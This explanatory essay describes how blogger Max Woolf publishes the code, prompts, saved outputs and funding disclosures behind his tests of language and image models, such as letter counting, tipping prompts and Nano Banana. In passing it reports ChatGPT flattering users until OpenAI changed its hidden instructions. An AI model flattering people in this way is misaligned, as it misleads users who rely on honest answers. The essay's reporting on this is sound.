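# How Max Woolf publishes the code, prompts and disclosures behind language-model and image-model experiments

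## Who Max Woolf is, who funds the work and why the code is public

Max Woolf is a data scientist in San Francisco who writes a blog about data and artificial intelligence and publishes free software under the username minimaxir. In many posts, Woolf gives a task to a language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) or to a model that makes images from descriptions, and reports the results. Woolf usually publishes the code and instructions with the post, so anyone can rerun the test and dispute the findings.

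Woolf was publishing code before the AI posts. Good First Issue's *minimaxir repositories*, an outside index of Woolf's projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists 159. Some are analyses of the forum Reddit that Woolf last updated in 2015 and 2016, and they include the code for redrawing the graphs. Woolf has continued to analyze data since. In *Predicting Average IMDb Movie Ratings Using Text Embeddings of Movie Metadata*, Woolf (2025) tried to predict a film's rating from descriptive data about it. In *The mysterious Hy3 LLM is topping OpenRouter Model Rankings*, Woolf (2026) used public traffic figures to ask why a Chinese model that hardly anyone discussed had so many paying users.

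In *The Greatest Threat to Generative AI is Humans Being Bad at Using it*, Woolf (2023) dates their work on AI-generated content to 2015, when the researcher Andrej Karpathy published a well-known post on small neural networks that write text. Woolf then built textgenrnn, which lets users train a small text-generating network, and gpt-2-simple, which lets them retrain OpenAI's early model GPT-2 on any texts they like. A later package, simpleaichat, connects programs to ChatGPT. Woolf's PyPI profile, *Max Woolf*, lists 13 projects on the index from which Python programmers install packages. Woolf said their main motives for building AI tools were fun and "improving shitposting".

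Woolf's best-known project, the Big List of Naughty Strings, is a text file of inputs that tend to break software. By November 2023 it had about 45,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. Woolf also spent five years as a "black box" software tester, testing software without seeing its code, much as outsiders do when they test a commercial language model.

In May 2025 Woolf described their day job as Senior Data Scientist at BuzzFeed, the online media company. In February 2026 Woolf still wrote of working as a data scientist but did not name an employer, so the BuzzFeed job is certain only as of May 2025.

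### How a test works, and what a reader can rerun

For one BuzzFeed project, the site's curators had drawn up a new tree of categories and subcategories for thousands of articles, but BuzzFeed had no labelled articles with which to train an ordinary classifier. Woolf wrote a script that had Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, label the articles one at a time. The script used the model's API, the interface through which a program sends prompts, the text a model receives as its instruction. Each prompt contained an article's details. The category tree and the instruction to return the best match were in a system prompt, which sets rules for all of a model's replies.

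Woolf also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0. Models do not always take the most likely next word, so the same prompt can give a different reply or image on each run. Woolf says replies become mostly repeatable at 0. Woolf uses 0.2 or 0.3 when a little variety helps, and gives 1.0 as the usual default. Because runs differ, a writer can also cherry-pick by making twenty and showing only the best. Woolf estimated in 2023 that well over 90 percent of AI output was bad even after people had picked out the best of it. If that is even roughly right, a single good example is weak evidence unless the writer says how many runs it took.

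Using the API also makes the experiments easier to check. Chat websites often add a system prompt that the user never sees and the company can change at any time. After ChatGPT became too flattering, OpenAI changed its hidden instructions to tell it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A screenshot from a chat site therefore leaves out part of what the model received. Woolf avoids these sites to control the output, but using the API also lets them publish everything they sent to the model.

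Woolf uses Jupyter notebooks for much of this material. A Jupyter notebook is a file that holds code, its output and notes together, so that a reader can see each step and run it again. Reproducing a result means rerunning the released code and prompts and getting output that supports the same conclusion, even if the output differs. This is useful, but the results of a badly designed test can also be reproduced. To confirm the conclusion, a reader also has to judge whether the test measured the right thing and whether another explanation would fit the results equally well.

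In Woolf's post on the Chinese model Hy3, the explanation does not follow from the figures. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one API, publishes how much text each model processes. On 25 May 2026 Hy3, made by Tencent, was far ahead of Claude. Price does not readily explain the lead, because Hy3 was not the cheapest model once discounts were counted. Its listed price was 6.6 cents per million tokens of input (tokens are the small pieces into which models divide text), against 10 cents for its nearest rival, DeepSeek V4 Flash. But providers charge less for text that they have already processed earlier in a conversation, and 98 percent of Hy3's traffic was input. With the discounts, OpenRouter's figures came to 3.4 cents for Hy3 and 1.8 cents for the DeepSeek model when bought from DeepSeek.

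Anyone can repeat that comparison, although OpenRouter updates the prices hourly, so the numbers will have changed. Hy3's popularity remains unexplained. Woolf explicitly guessed that one large app with no ties to Tencent was using the model to process data, but admitted to still not understanding it. Repeating the comparison wouldn't settle the question because the public figures never showed who the customers were.

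### Why the code is public

Woolf explains why they publish their data and code in *Become a sponsor to Max Woolf*, the page where they ask GitHub users for donations. In the November 2024 version, Woolf argues that data analysis has become a popular tool for clickbait, and that the articles rarely include their data or methods, making it "impossible for others to verify the conclusions" or learn anything from the data. Woolf intends to change that, and writes that all of their data, and all of the code they use to get, process and chart it, is open for others to consult and improve.

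The argument is about articles with charts, but it applies fairly well to tests of language models. Saved outputs matter more in a model test, because a company can change or retire the model Woolf tested, and the published prompt may then no longer reproduce the published reply. In an ordinary data analysis, such as one using a saved table of Reddit posts, the data stays the same, so the code and data are normally enough.

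"All" also overstates how much Woolf publishes. Woolf outlined the BuzzFeed projects and quoted the system prompts, but gave no error rate for the article labels, saying only that they were appropriate. Woolf has also withheld at least one script for generating images. In 2023 Woolf wanted to release a Big List of Naughty Prompts, a collection of offensive requests that developers could try on a new model before launch, but decided against it. They expected some people to read the list as an instruction manual, the press to describe it that way, and harassment to follow. This was a reasonable worry, and the decision shows that Woolf will withhold work when the personal risk seems high enough.

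Publishing code also creates maintenance work. In November 2023 Woolf complained that users had asked whether simpleaichat was dead, when nothing in it had broken and Woolf had only taken a break. By then Woolf had stopped releasing small one-off projects and AI models, because each release brings requests for help years later, whenever software it depends on changes. For the same reason, a reader who tries to rerun an old experiment may find that its code no longer runs.

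### Money, employer and AI companies

Woolf takes donations through Patreon and GitHub Sponsors. On the PyPI page for *gemimg*, a package for sending prompts to Google's image models, they say these contributions support their open-source projects and promise to put them to "good creative use". In November 2024, donors on GitHub could choose a custom amount or one of two fixed monthly tiers. The $5 tier offered only thanks, while the $200 tier came with an invitation to Woolf's private repositories (project folders of code, with their history) for work in progress.

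The larger tier conflicts slightly with the argument for openness, since it lets a paying sponsor see some work before other readers can. This probably matters little in practice. Woolf had one current sponsor and eleven past ones, two of them anonymous, and even at 200 dollars a month a single sponsor would bring in only 2,400 dollars a year. Patreon may bring in more. Woolf gives no figure for it beside the appeals for money, but wrote in November 2023 that they would gladly leave their job for open-source work if it paid an equivalent salary, which it evidently did not. Woolf lives on the salary from that job, and donors have little influence over what the tests find.

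Woolf names BuzzFeed when drawing examples from work there, which is where a reader needs the disclosure. In these examples an employee describes their own successes with a supplier's product, so they are likely to be favourable. Woolf does qualify them, saying that the models got each project about 80 percent of the way in an hour or two and that the remaining 20 percent took longer.

Reputation and habit seem to me the interests most likely to influence Woolf's tests, and the disclosures mention them only indirectly. Woolf maintains packages that are useful only as long as the commercial models behind them are, and has an audience that rewards strong claims for or against AI. The pressure comes from both sides. In 2023 Woolf wrote of losing friends and professional opportunities in AI after criticising LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, and of losing other friends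 in journalism and the arts for not criticising AI enough.

For comparison, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, lists every source of financial support since the start of 2008 in *Disclosure Statement*. The newsletter has supplied more than 90 percent of Lee's income since the start of 2024. A conference Lee worked on in 2025 brought in less than 10 percent of that year's income, and Google paid for an internship in 2010. The list also includes a brother's gift from the sale of a company to Google and free web hosting from a friend. Lee names the three companies in which they hold individual shares and promises not to cover them.

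| | Woolf | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of money | Patreon, GitHub Sponsors, a salary | Every source since 2008 |
| Amounts | Sponsor tiers only | Shares of income, or sums for small items |
| Investments | No statement | Three holdings named, the rest in index funds |
| Employer or main work | BuzzFeed, as of May 2025 | The newsletter, since March 2023 |

Lee's list lets a reader rule out other sources of money, while Woolf's disclosures identify some sources without showing whether there are others. It would be unfair to hold the two to the same standard, since Lee reports on the industry for a living and Woolf blogs about it in their spare time. Still, adding a few lines on investments and dealings with AI companies would take Woolf very little effort.

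In the long posts of February and May 2026, Woolf doesn't say whether they received payment, free credits or early access. This is normal for a personal blog and doesn't suggest that they did. Woolf's descriptions of their own use read like a customer's. They tried Claude Opus 4.5 after Anthropic had released it to everyone, and in July 2026 they wrote about moving from OpenAI's $20 monthly plan for Codex to the $100 one. Codex is a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects code in a loop with little human help.

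OpenAI restored every Codex subscriber's weekly allowance for free six times between 9 and 17 July, including Woolf's. Woolf valued a full reset at 25 dollars on their plan, and complained that most of the recent ones had come when over half the allowance was unspent. They also gave a cynical explanation, that resets keep heavy users from running out and trying a competitor. Since every subscriber got the resets, they are a weak reason to suspect Woolf. But Woolf also described inventing projects to use up the allowance, and a subscription can influence what a person tests without anyone intending it.

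### AI in the writing and in the code

Woolf does not use language models to write the blog, and explained why in May 2025. Models could not imitate Woolf's style, even with old posts as examples, and produced something nearer to "Marvel movie dialogue". Woolf would not use a model that could, because they consider it a misrepresentation of authorship to publish under their own name a text that is mostly someone else's words. They also write about recent events, and models are more likely to make things up about those. In February 2026 Woolf repeated that they did not use models for writing, and added that they had made their tone more sardonic to fend off accusations that they did.

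Woolf does use models to criticize nearly finished drafts, prompting them to write five comments in the style of a cynical commenter on the technology forum Hacker News. One criticism generated for the May 2025 post was that the BuzzFeed examples were too simple. Woolf expanded the examples and published the log of the exchange. Readers can't verify that the prose is Woolf's own, but Woolf volunteered the one use of a model that a strict reader might object to, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

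The rule for code is different, and it has changed. In May 2025 Woolf had little interest in even trying coding agents, but by early 2026 they had changed their mind. On the PyPI page for *nndex*, a package that searches large tables of numbers for the closest matches, Woolf discloses that they produced most of the code with help from GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. They also say they reviewed all of the code, wrote numerous tests and benchmarks, and edited the documentation. This is a good disclosure because readers learn which models helped draft the code, what Woolf did, and that Woolf vouches for the result.

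All of this fits a view Woolf set out in October 2023. They argued that the backlash against AI gives people a reason to hide their use of it, so social media sites should require users to state whether an image is AI-generated, or image files should carry a standard tag saying so. In May 2025 Woolf, who had criticised much of the field while taking part in it, said they were drafting a personal ethics statement on generative AI. A year later the October 2023 post was still the only one under the blog's "AI Ethics" tag, so if Woolf has published the statement, it is under another tag or elsewhere.

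## Testing text models with repeated runs

In July 2020, samples of writing by GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, spread widely online. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Only people OpenAI had invited could use it, so everyone else had to judge it by what those people chose to post.

Some people who published GPT-3's writing admitted to choosing among its outputs. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, had GPT-3 respond to a set of philosophers' essays about it. Synced (2020), an AI news site, quoted him as admitting to "cherry-picking at two levels", partly because some sentences were not GPT-3's first output.

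OpenAI had invited Woolf too, and with its permission Woolf published a script for querying GPT-3 along with many of the results. In the repository *gpt-3-experiments* (minimaxir, 2020), Woolf describes all the texts as "completely unedited and uncurated" except where noted. Each prompt has one text at temperature 0 and ten each at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2, so readers can look through all 31 to see what a typical one is like.

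Woolf also fed their own tweets to GPT-3 and had it write new ones. They estimated that 30 to 40 percent were funny enough to use, compared with 5 to 10 percent for GPT-2. Willison (2020), a programmer and blogger, quoted the estimate on 18 July, along with Woolf's conclusion that a model that fails 60 to 70 percent of the time is unsuitable for a commercial product. The figures are now out of date, and they reflect one person's opinion of which tweets were funny.

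They can still be used to calculate the effect of cherry-picking. Suppose each run independently has a 35 percent chance of being good. The chance that ten runs all fail is 0.65^10, or about 1.3 percent, so someone who makes ten runs has a 98.7 percent chance of getting at least one good sample to post. At GPT-2's rates, the chance of at least one good sample in ten runs is between 40 and 65 percent. With a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries, a user who makes 300 runs has a 95 percent chance of getting one. The same calculation applies when someone posts a single good image.

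*GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about prompts for fiction, also gives counts, as Woolf does. It shows the first five results for each of four prompts without cherry-picking, though its writer admits to cherry-picking in most of their earlier posts. In 4 of 24 tries, GPT-3 produced something other than a story. The writer presumably left those four out of the 20 samples, but readers can account for them because the post gives the count.

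### Counting the b's in "blueberry"

In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, users of the social network Bluesky noticed that ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry". In the most widely shared exchange, ChatGPT kept answering three even though Kieran Healy repeatedly corrected it. Many commenters on Hacker News dismissed the mistake, arguing that language models fundamentally can't count letters because they receive text as tokens. Xu and Ma, in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, list tokens, model design and training data as the popular explanations for such failures. People who accept any of these explanations tend to believe that the failure comes from a model's initial training and is probably inevitable.

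Woolf doubted that tokens could explain this case. Healy had typed the word in several formats, some of which split it into single letters, and had still got three. On 12 August, Woolf published a test of the commenters' claim in *Natural Language Processing*, the part of their blog on language models. If language models in general can't count letters, all of them should do badly on "blueberry". One model that answers correctly hundreds of times is enough to refute the claim, so it is much easier to test than a claim about how good models are overall.

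Woolf chose ten models. Five came from OpenAI (GPT-5 Chat, Mini and Nano, and the downloadable gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4), two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) and one, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woolf kept reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, separate from the others because they should in theory count better.

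A script sent the question to every model through OpenRouter, as many times as Woolf specified, and saved each reply. Woolf usually sets the temperature to 0, but here they left it at the default and added no system prompt, because they wanted results close to what an ordinary user would get. The default temperature was the right choice for this question, because at 0 a model gives mostly the same reply each time, so hundreds of runs would show little more than one. The match with ordinary use is imperfect, since people who use ChatGPT's website also get its hidden system prompt, and in August 2025 they got a "router" that passed each question to a stronger or weaker version of GPT-5.

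Woolf began with an older question, the number of r's in "strawberry", and asked each model 100 times. Nine models were right every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two or four. Most models had failed this question a year earlier, and it had become so famous that Woolf suspected AI companies of training their models on it. People had been discussing the number of b's in "blueberry" for about a week, too short a time to affect the training of models already released.

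For the main test, Woolf ran 274 trials of the question "How many times does the letter b appear in blueberry". This was probably 274 for each model, though Woolf doesn't say so explicitly, because Woolf describes it as more than the 100 in the first test, and 274 split among ten models would be only about 27 each.

A reply can contain several numbers, or give the answer as "once", so a simple text search would make mistakes. Woolf instead had a separate language model read each reply and extract the count. This scorer sometimes marked correct replies as wrong. Woolf found and fixed these errors, which they put at 0.5 percent, and published a list of them with the notebook used to fix them. In the post, Woolf doesn't mention checking for the opposite error, wrong replies that the scorer marked as correct.

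Most of the models got a perfect score, including some that don't reason before they answer. GPT-5 Chat did badly, although it had no trouble with "strawberry". In one reply it found its third b by spelling the word "blueberrby". Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b also made mistakes. One of Gemini's reasoning traces placed two b's in the middle of the word, and gpt-oss-20b once concluded without counting that the likely answer was one. To rule out OpenRouter as the cause, Woolf sent the question to GPT-5 Chat through OpenAI's own API and got similarly poor results.

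This refutes the claim that language models can't count letters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the router was broken at the time of the failures on Bluesky, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Woolf got the same strange answers later and outside the ChatGPT website, so the broken router was probably not the main cause.

Woolf released the notebook on GitHub and the saved replies on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Readers can use the replies to repeat the scoring or dispute it. For example, many of the GPT-5 Chat replies that Woolf counted as correct first state that there are three b's, then go through the letters and end with two. A reader who thinks a confident false start should count as a failure can rescore these replies without paying for new runs.

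### How much a run count supports

A success rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. For success rates near 0 or 100 percent, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If a share p of n runs succeeded, the 95 percent interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 19 correct answers out of 20 this gives about 76 to 99 percent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), gives 85 to 105 percent, which is impossible at the top and too optimistic at the bottom. A model with 19 out of 20 might therefore fail one time in four, or one time in a hundred. More runs narrow the range:

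| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 76 to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 84 to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96 to 100% |
| 260 of 274 | 92 to 97% |
| 274 of 274 | 98.6 to 100% |

Woolf gives no confidence intervals in the post, but a model with a perfect score over 274 runs very likely answers this question correctly at least 98 percent of the time.

The interval covers only this question, with these settings, in that week. A thousand more runs on "blueberry" would not show how a model does on other words. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, found that Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, kept suggesting as late as June 2026 that "Google" contains a P. To measure letter counting in general, Woolf would have needed to test many words, with fewer runs of each. Woolf called the test informal and recommended further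 research, "ideally with questions that do not involve fruit".

### Tips and threats

The "blueberry" test had an obvious right answer. In February 2024, Woolf had tested a vaguer question, whether a model works better when the prompt offers it a tip. Woolf had earlier shown an example in which a tip seemed to help, but a commenter on Hacker News objected that there was no way to measure the effect. Woolf then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a ChatGPT model, for stories of exactly 200 characters, because a program can measure length precisely.

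Woolf collected 100 stories without an incentive and 100 for each of three cash tips, then tested other rewards and penalties, for a total of nine of each. The rewards included world peace and a lifetime supply of chocolate, and the penalties ranged from a $500 fine to death, written in capital letters. For each incentive, Woolf calculated the average squared difference between the stories' lengths and 200 characters, so a story of 300 characters counted four times as heavily as one of 250. They also used a statistical test to compare the spread of lengths under each incentive with the spread without one. The test gives a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the incentive had no effect.

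Most of the p-values were high. A few were below the usual threshold of 0.05, as one would expect from so many comparisons. If none of the 18 incentives worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 percent. Selecting only the prompts with low p-values would be cherry-picking, just like selecting only the best outputs. Woolf recognised the problem and refused to use those few results as evidence.

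Woolf then tested all 100 combinations of a reward (or none) and a penalty (or none), with 30 stories for each, and generated 200 new stories for each of the best six. The new runs were a sensible precaution, since the top results out of 100 usually owe something to luck. Stories from all six still averaged close to 200 characters, though some were far too long. The winning combination promised the model true love and threatened it with the loss of all its friends.

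A second experiment measured quality. GPT-4 wrote one short news article for each of the 100 combinations and then graded the articles. Each score was based on the probability that GPT-4 would answer "Yes" when asked whether the text was good enough to need no edits. Woolf found no pattern. The top score, 95 out of 100, went to a prompt that combined making the model's mother proud with threatening its job, though both incentives had done badly in the length test. One of the best articles came from a prompt with no incentive. With only one article per combination, the experiment could hardly distinguish a good incentive from a lucky run. Woolf called the whole investigation inconclusive and said it needed larger samples.

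In May 2025 Woolf was much more confident, writing that additions such as financial incentives, or telling a model to improve its output, have "a quantifiable positive impact" on how well it follows the prompt and on the quality of the text. The tip test doesn't support this. It gave weak signs of an effect on following instructions and none on quality, and as recently as January 2025 Woolf had written that their research left the benefit of such incentives unclear. Woolf may have learned more from daily use, but the May post has no new measurements of tipping. Readers can see the mismatch only because Woolf published the earlier test.

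Later evidence also went against tipping. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested tips, threats and emotional appeals on five models, using 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They asked each question 25 times per condition and found no meaningful overall effect. On individual questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35. Some of that may be chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 runs will typically differ by about 14 points, and thousands of such comparisons will include some much bigger gaps. Meincke and colleagues measured correct answers, not whether models kept to a length limit, so a small effect of the kind Woolf first looked for remains possible.

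### Asking for better code

There is more evidence for the other half of Woolf's May 2025 remark, on telling a model to do better. In January 2025 Woolf invented a small programming problem for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that the model could not have memorised the answer. Given a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, the program had to find the difference between the smallest and largest whose digits add up to 30. Claude's first version took 657 milliseconds on Woolf's laptop. Woolf then replied "write better code" four times. In a second conversation they put detailed rules for fast code in a system prompt and, with each request for an improvement, told the model that it had been fined $100.

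| Version | Speed with "write better code" | Speed with detailed rules and fines |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1x (657 ms) | 59x |
| After 1 request | 2.7x | 9.1x, wrong digit sums |
| After 2 requests | 5.1x, after Woolf's fixes | 65x, after a fix, wrong digit sums |
| After 3 requests | 4.1x | 100x, after a fix, wrong digit sums |
| After 4 requests | 100x | 95x, correct |

The code got faster, and the detailed rules produced gains sooner, but they also introduced subtler bugs. For three versions in a row, the program added up digits as if the numbers were in base 16, so the speeds recorded for those versions came from code that gave wrong answers. In the last round, Woolf told Claude to fix the sums instead of asking for more speed. In the other conversation, Claude had by the fourth request added "enterprise" features that nobody wanted, such as a system for logging performance figures.

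Woolf timed the programs repeatedly but had each conversation only once, so the test shows that asking again can make code a hundred times faster, but not how often it does. The difference between the two columns could also be partly due to luck. Woolf published both conversations unedited along with the benchmark code, so a reader can run every version and check its answers. Woolf later tried the idea again with coding agents.

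### What can defeat a rerun

A reader who reruns one of these tests may get different results even if Woolf did everything right, most simply because the company has withdrawn or changed the model. In a January 2025 test, Woolf specified a dated version, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. For GPT-5 Chat on OpenAI's API, they used gpt-5-chat-latest, a name that OpenAI can reassign to a newer model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns of silent changes behind commercial APIs and recommends that researchers report the model version, settings and date, and archive the raw outputs. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) adds that companies may change both a model and how they run it without documenting either.

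Chat websites are unsuitable for rerunning the experiments because they have hidden prompts and different settings. In the "better code" post, Woolf asks readers not to send a message if they don't get the same results there.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the variation either. In the 2020 repository, Woolf described GPT-3's output at 0 as deterministic, meaning that the same prompt always gives the same text. By 2025 they wrote "mostly deterministic", which is closer to the truth. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating identical prompts at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9 percent with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, though the replies shared most of their words. At temperature 0.7, almost every reply was new.

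In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines gave a technical explanation of why a language model can reply differently to the same prompt. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model does a huge number of additions for each token, and when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first. The rest of the reply can then differ too.

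According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the variation comes mainly from changes in how many other people are using the server. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the additions. The reply therefore depends partly on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. Many people had blamed the chips, whose many cores work at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run, but the paper reports that the same calculation repeated on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

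Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the replies. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies before the fix and one after it, but a job that had taken 26 seconds now took 42. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34 percent in SGLang, a program for running open models, as described in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A reader with suitable hardware could use this approach for the two gpt-oss models in the "blueberry" test, but not for GPT-5 Chat or Claude, which run only on servers that the reader doesn't control.

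Some models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore ran its whole GPT-5 task three times. The success rate was close to 96 percent each time, although the test cases could differ. An overall rate can be stable even when individual replies vary, so a rerun is more likely to reproduce Woolf's counts over hundreds of runs than the exact code from one conversation with Claude.

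Once a model is no longer available, a reader with the saved outputs can still count the b's in GPT-5 Chat's replies again, look for the scorer's mistakes, or apply a stricter standard, but can't try a different word or prompt. The reader also has to trust that Woolf saved every reply and changed none of them.

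## Publishing prompts and notebooks for image tests

Because a picture rarely has one right answer that a program can check, Woolf tests image models with prompts full of specific requirements. He publishes the prompts next to the pictures so readers can compare the two. The main example is a long post from 13 November 2025 about Nano Banana, the popular name for Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

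That post, Woolf's *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for extremely nuanced AI image generation* (2025), also contains their clearest argument for publishing prompts. Woolf thought many people still believed that ChatGPT was the only way to make AI images and that all AI images were sloppy and tinted yellow. They thought only "evidence and reproducibility" could change this. So they included the prompts in the text, apologising for the resulting 26-minute read, and released Jupyter notebooks covering each image. Woolf told readers they could paste the prompts into AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, and get "similar results".

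The pictures vary from run to run, so a reader reproduces one of these tests by generating a new picture that meets the same requirements.

### The API and gemimg

Nano Banana was free in Google's Gemini app, but Woolf paid about 4 cents an image to use the API and avoid the hidden system prompts of chat websites, as in the text tests. The API also leaves out the visible watermark that the free tools put in the corner of each picture, but its images still contain an invisible one called SynthID. According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, SynthID is in every image its models make.

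Using Google's API directly requires some tedious code to convert images, so Woolf wrote a package, gemimg, to handle the conversion. It is free to use or change. One line of code sends a prompt with any input pictures and saves the result. An option described on gemimg's PyPI page stores the prompt in the image file, so anyone with the original file can read it.

Woolf left back-and-forth conversations out of gemimg, mainly to keep it small. This also makes tests easier to rerun, since no earlier exchange can affect the image. By default, the package shrinks large input images to 1,024 pixels on the longer side, so anyone repeating a test without it may need to resize them too.

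Publishing the code let other people improve it. On the day of the post, Willison (2025) published a short entry with the same title, describing how he used a coding agent to add a command-line interface to gemimg. He sent the change to Woolf, and the package now has one.

### Requirements a reader can check

One prompt asked for three kittens and listed about fifteen requirements. The left kitten had to have black and silver fur, denim overalls and a denim cap. The middle one needed white and gold fur, a long gold goatee and a gold monocle. The right one had to wear a San Francisco Giants jersey, and Woolf gave its two fur colours only as web colour codes. All three had to lie facing the camera on a bed in a Victorian mansion. Each also needed two different eye colours to match its fur, so the model had to use colours from earlier in the prompt.

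The original Stable Diffusion, an image model from 2022, accepted only 77 tokens of text, or a couple of sentences. Nano Banana accepts 32,768, so Woolf could write a detailed specification.

Woolf reported that Nano Banana followed every rule. Readers can check this against the picture, although a few of the rules are unclear. Woolf wanted all three kittens placed by the "rule of thirds", which puts subjects on the lines that divide a picture into thirds. Only two such lines divide the width, so kittens at the left, middle and right can't each have one. Woolf also banned text from the picture, but a Giants jersey normally has lettering on it.

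The list of rules is more useful than a judgment of whether a picture is beautiful, because people can settle a disagreement about a rule, such as one requiring a monocle, by looking at the picture. The list also allows partial scores, and someone who makes fifty pictures can count how many break each rule.

Woolf cares little about leaderboards that rank image models by looks. In December 2025, he tested OpenAI's new gpt-image-1.5, which was ahead of Google's best model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. He asked for a picture of a short computer program spelled out in fridge magnets, and the model left out part of the program and added stray hyphens. A voter comparing attractive pictures could easily miss these mistakes.

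The test with "Ugly Sonic" used a shorter list. Ugly Sonic is the nickname of the video-game character Sonic the Hedgehog as he appeared in a 2019 film trailer. Woolf wanted a picture of him shaking hands with Barack Obama, and expected that a model might simply draw the ordinary Sonic. Before showing any results, they listed four features that set Ugly Sonic apart:

- a lanky build
- a white chest
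- blue arms with bare white hands, where the ordinary Sonic wears gloves
- small eyes without eyebrows

The list came first in the post, but readers can't know whether Woolf wrote it before running the test. The timing matters little because the list describes differences between two existing designs, which Woolf showed side by side in a picture.

Given two reference pictures, Nano Banana drew a Sonic with gloves and a build that wasn't lanky enough. Woolf still wrote that it was "definitely" Ugly Sonic, although it failed two of the four points. Woolf then described the image in the prompt as a Pulitzer-winning cover photo for *The New York Times*, and the model drew a whole newspaper page with a character closer to the ordinary Sonic. When Woolf banned text, the page and the gloves disappeared and the chest was white. Finally, Woolf supplied all seventeen pictures they had of Ugly Sonic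 and got a version with white hands and no eyebrows.

Woolf also concluded that the Pulitzer phrase improved the composition. Readers can't judge this from the four features, and the post compares only one picture from each version of the prompt. On the gemimg page, Woolf says such phrases "definitely have an impact" but gives no figures. In the tipping experiment, Woolf had generated thousands of stories and still called the result inconclusive. Generating ten pictures with the phrase and ten without would have cost about 80 cents, and people who didn't know which were which could have picked the better ones.

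### Corrections and reuse

Woolf usually starts testing an image model by asking for a skull-shaped pancake topped with blueberries and maple syrup. After Nano Banana made one, Woolf asked for five changes at once, including a strawberry in the left eye socket and a blackberry in the right, and wrote that the model made all five correctly.

Woolf, who posts on Hacker News as minimaxir, shared the post there under the title *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for nuanced AI image generation*. One reader, mFixman, noticed that the strawberry was on the viewer's left, which is the skull's right. Others defended the model, including one who argued that "the left eye socket" means the one on the viewer's left, and that Woolf should have written "its left eye socket" if he meant the skull's left.

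Woolf admitted missing the problem and called this embarrassing because they had pointed out the same kind of mistake later in the post, where a character's hands were swapped. They added a note about the ambiguity under the picture, linked to the reader's comment, and left the original claim in place. This is a good way to correct a post because readers can see both the mistake and who caught it. The correction was possible because Woolf had published the exact prompt. With only the picture and a summary, nobody could have told whether the model or the prompt had caused the mistake.

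Another reader disputed Woolf's statement that only the necessary parts of the pancake picture had changed. The reader argued that models redraw everything, with small differences in texture, lighting and scale. Woolf replied that Nano Banana was much better than other models at avoiding this. Neither gave a measurement, but the claim is easy to test by repeating the edit and comparing the original and edited pictures pixel by pixel.

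A week after Woolf's post, Google released Nano Banana Pro, a more expensive model. In *Nano Banana Pro aka gemini-3-pro-image-preview*, Willison (2025) tried it with the pancake prompt and the five edits. Pro also put the strawberry on the viewer's left. It made the cookie that was supposed to replace the plate, but set it on an ordinary plate. Willison's test doesn't confirm Woolf's results for the original model, but it shows that another person can reuse the prompts and describe specific successes and failures.

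### The same tests on Nano Banana Pro

Woolf reran many of the tests on Pro in December 2025. Pro cost 13.4 cents an image at its standard sizes, compared with 3.9 cents for the original.

| Test | Nano Banana | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a selfie into a Studio Ghibli cartoon | Failed | Passed |
| Program in fridge magnets | Wrong indentation and colours | Right indentation, imperfect colours |
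| Draw a web page from its code | Good layout, poor lettering and proportions | Much better |
| Three kittens | Followed every rule | Followed the rules, but looked uncanny |
| Ugly Sonic from two pictures | Gloves, not lanky enough | Ordinary Sonic |
| Ugly Sonic from seventeen pictures | White hands, no eyebrows | Even less like Ugly Sonic |

In the kitten test, both models followed the rules, but Woolf preferred the original model's picture because Pro's kittens looked weird and clashed with their surroundings. A list of requirements can miss such flaws. Woolf disliked having to compare pictures "by vibes alone", but openly disclosed doing so.

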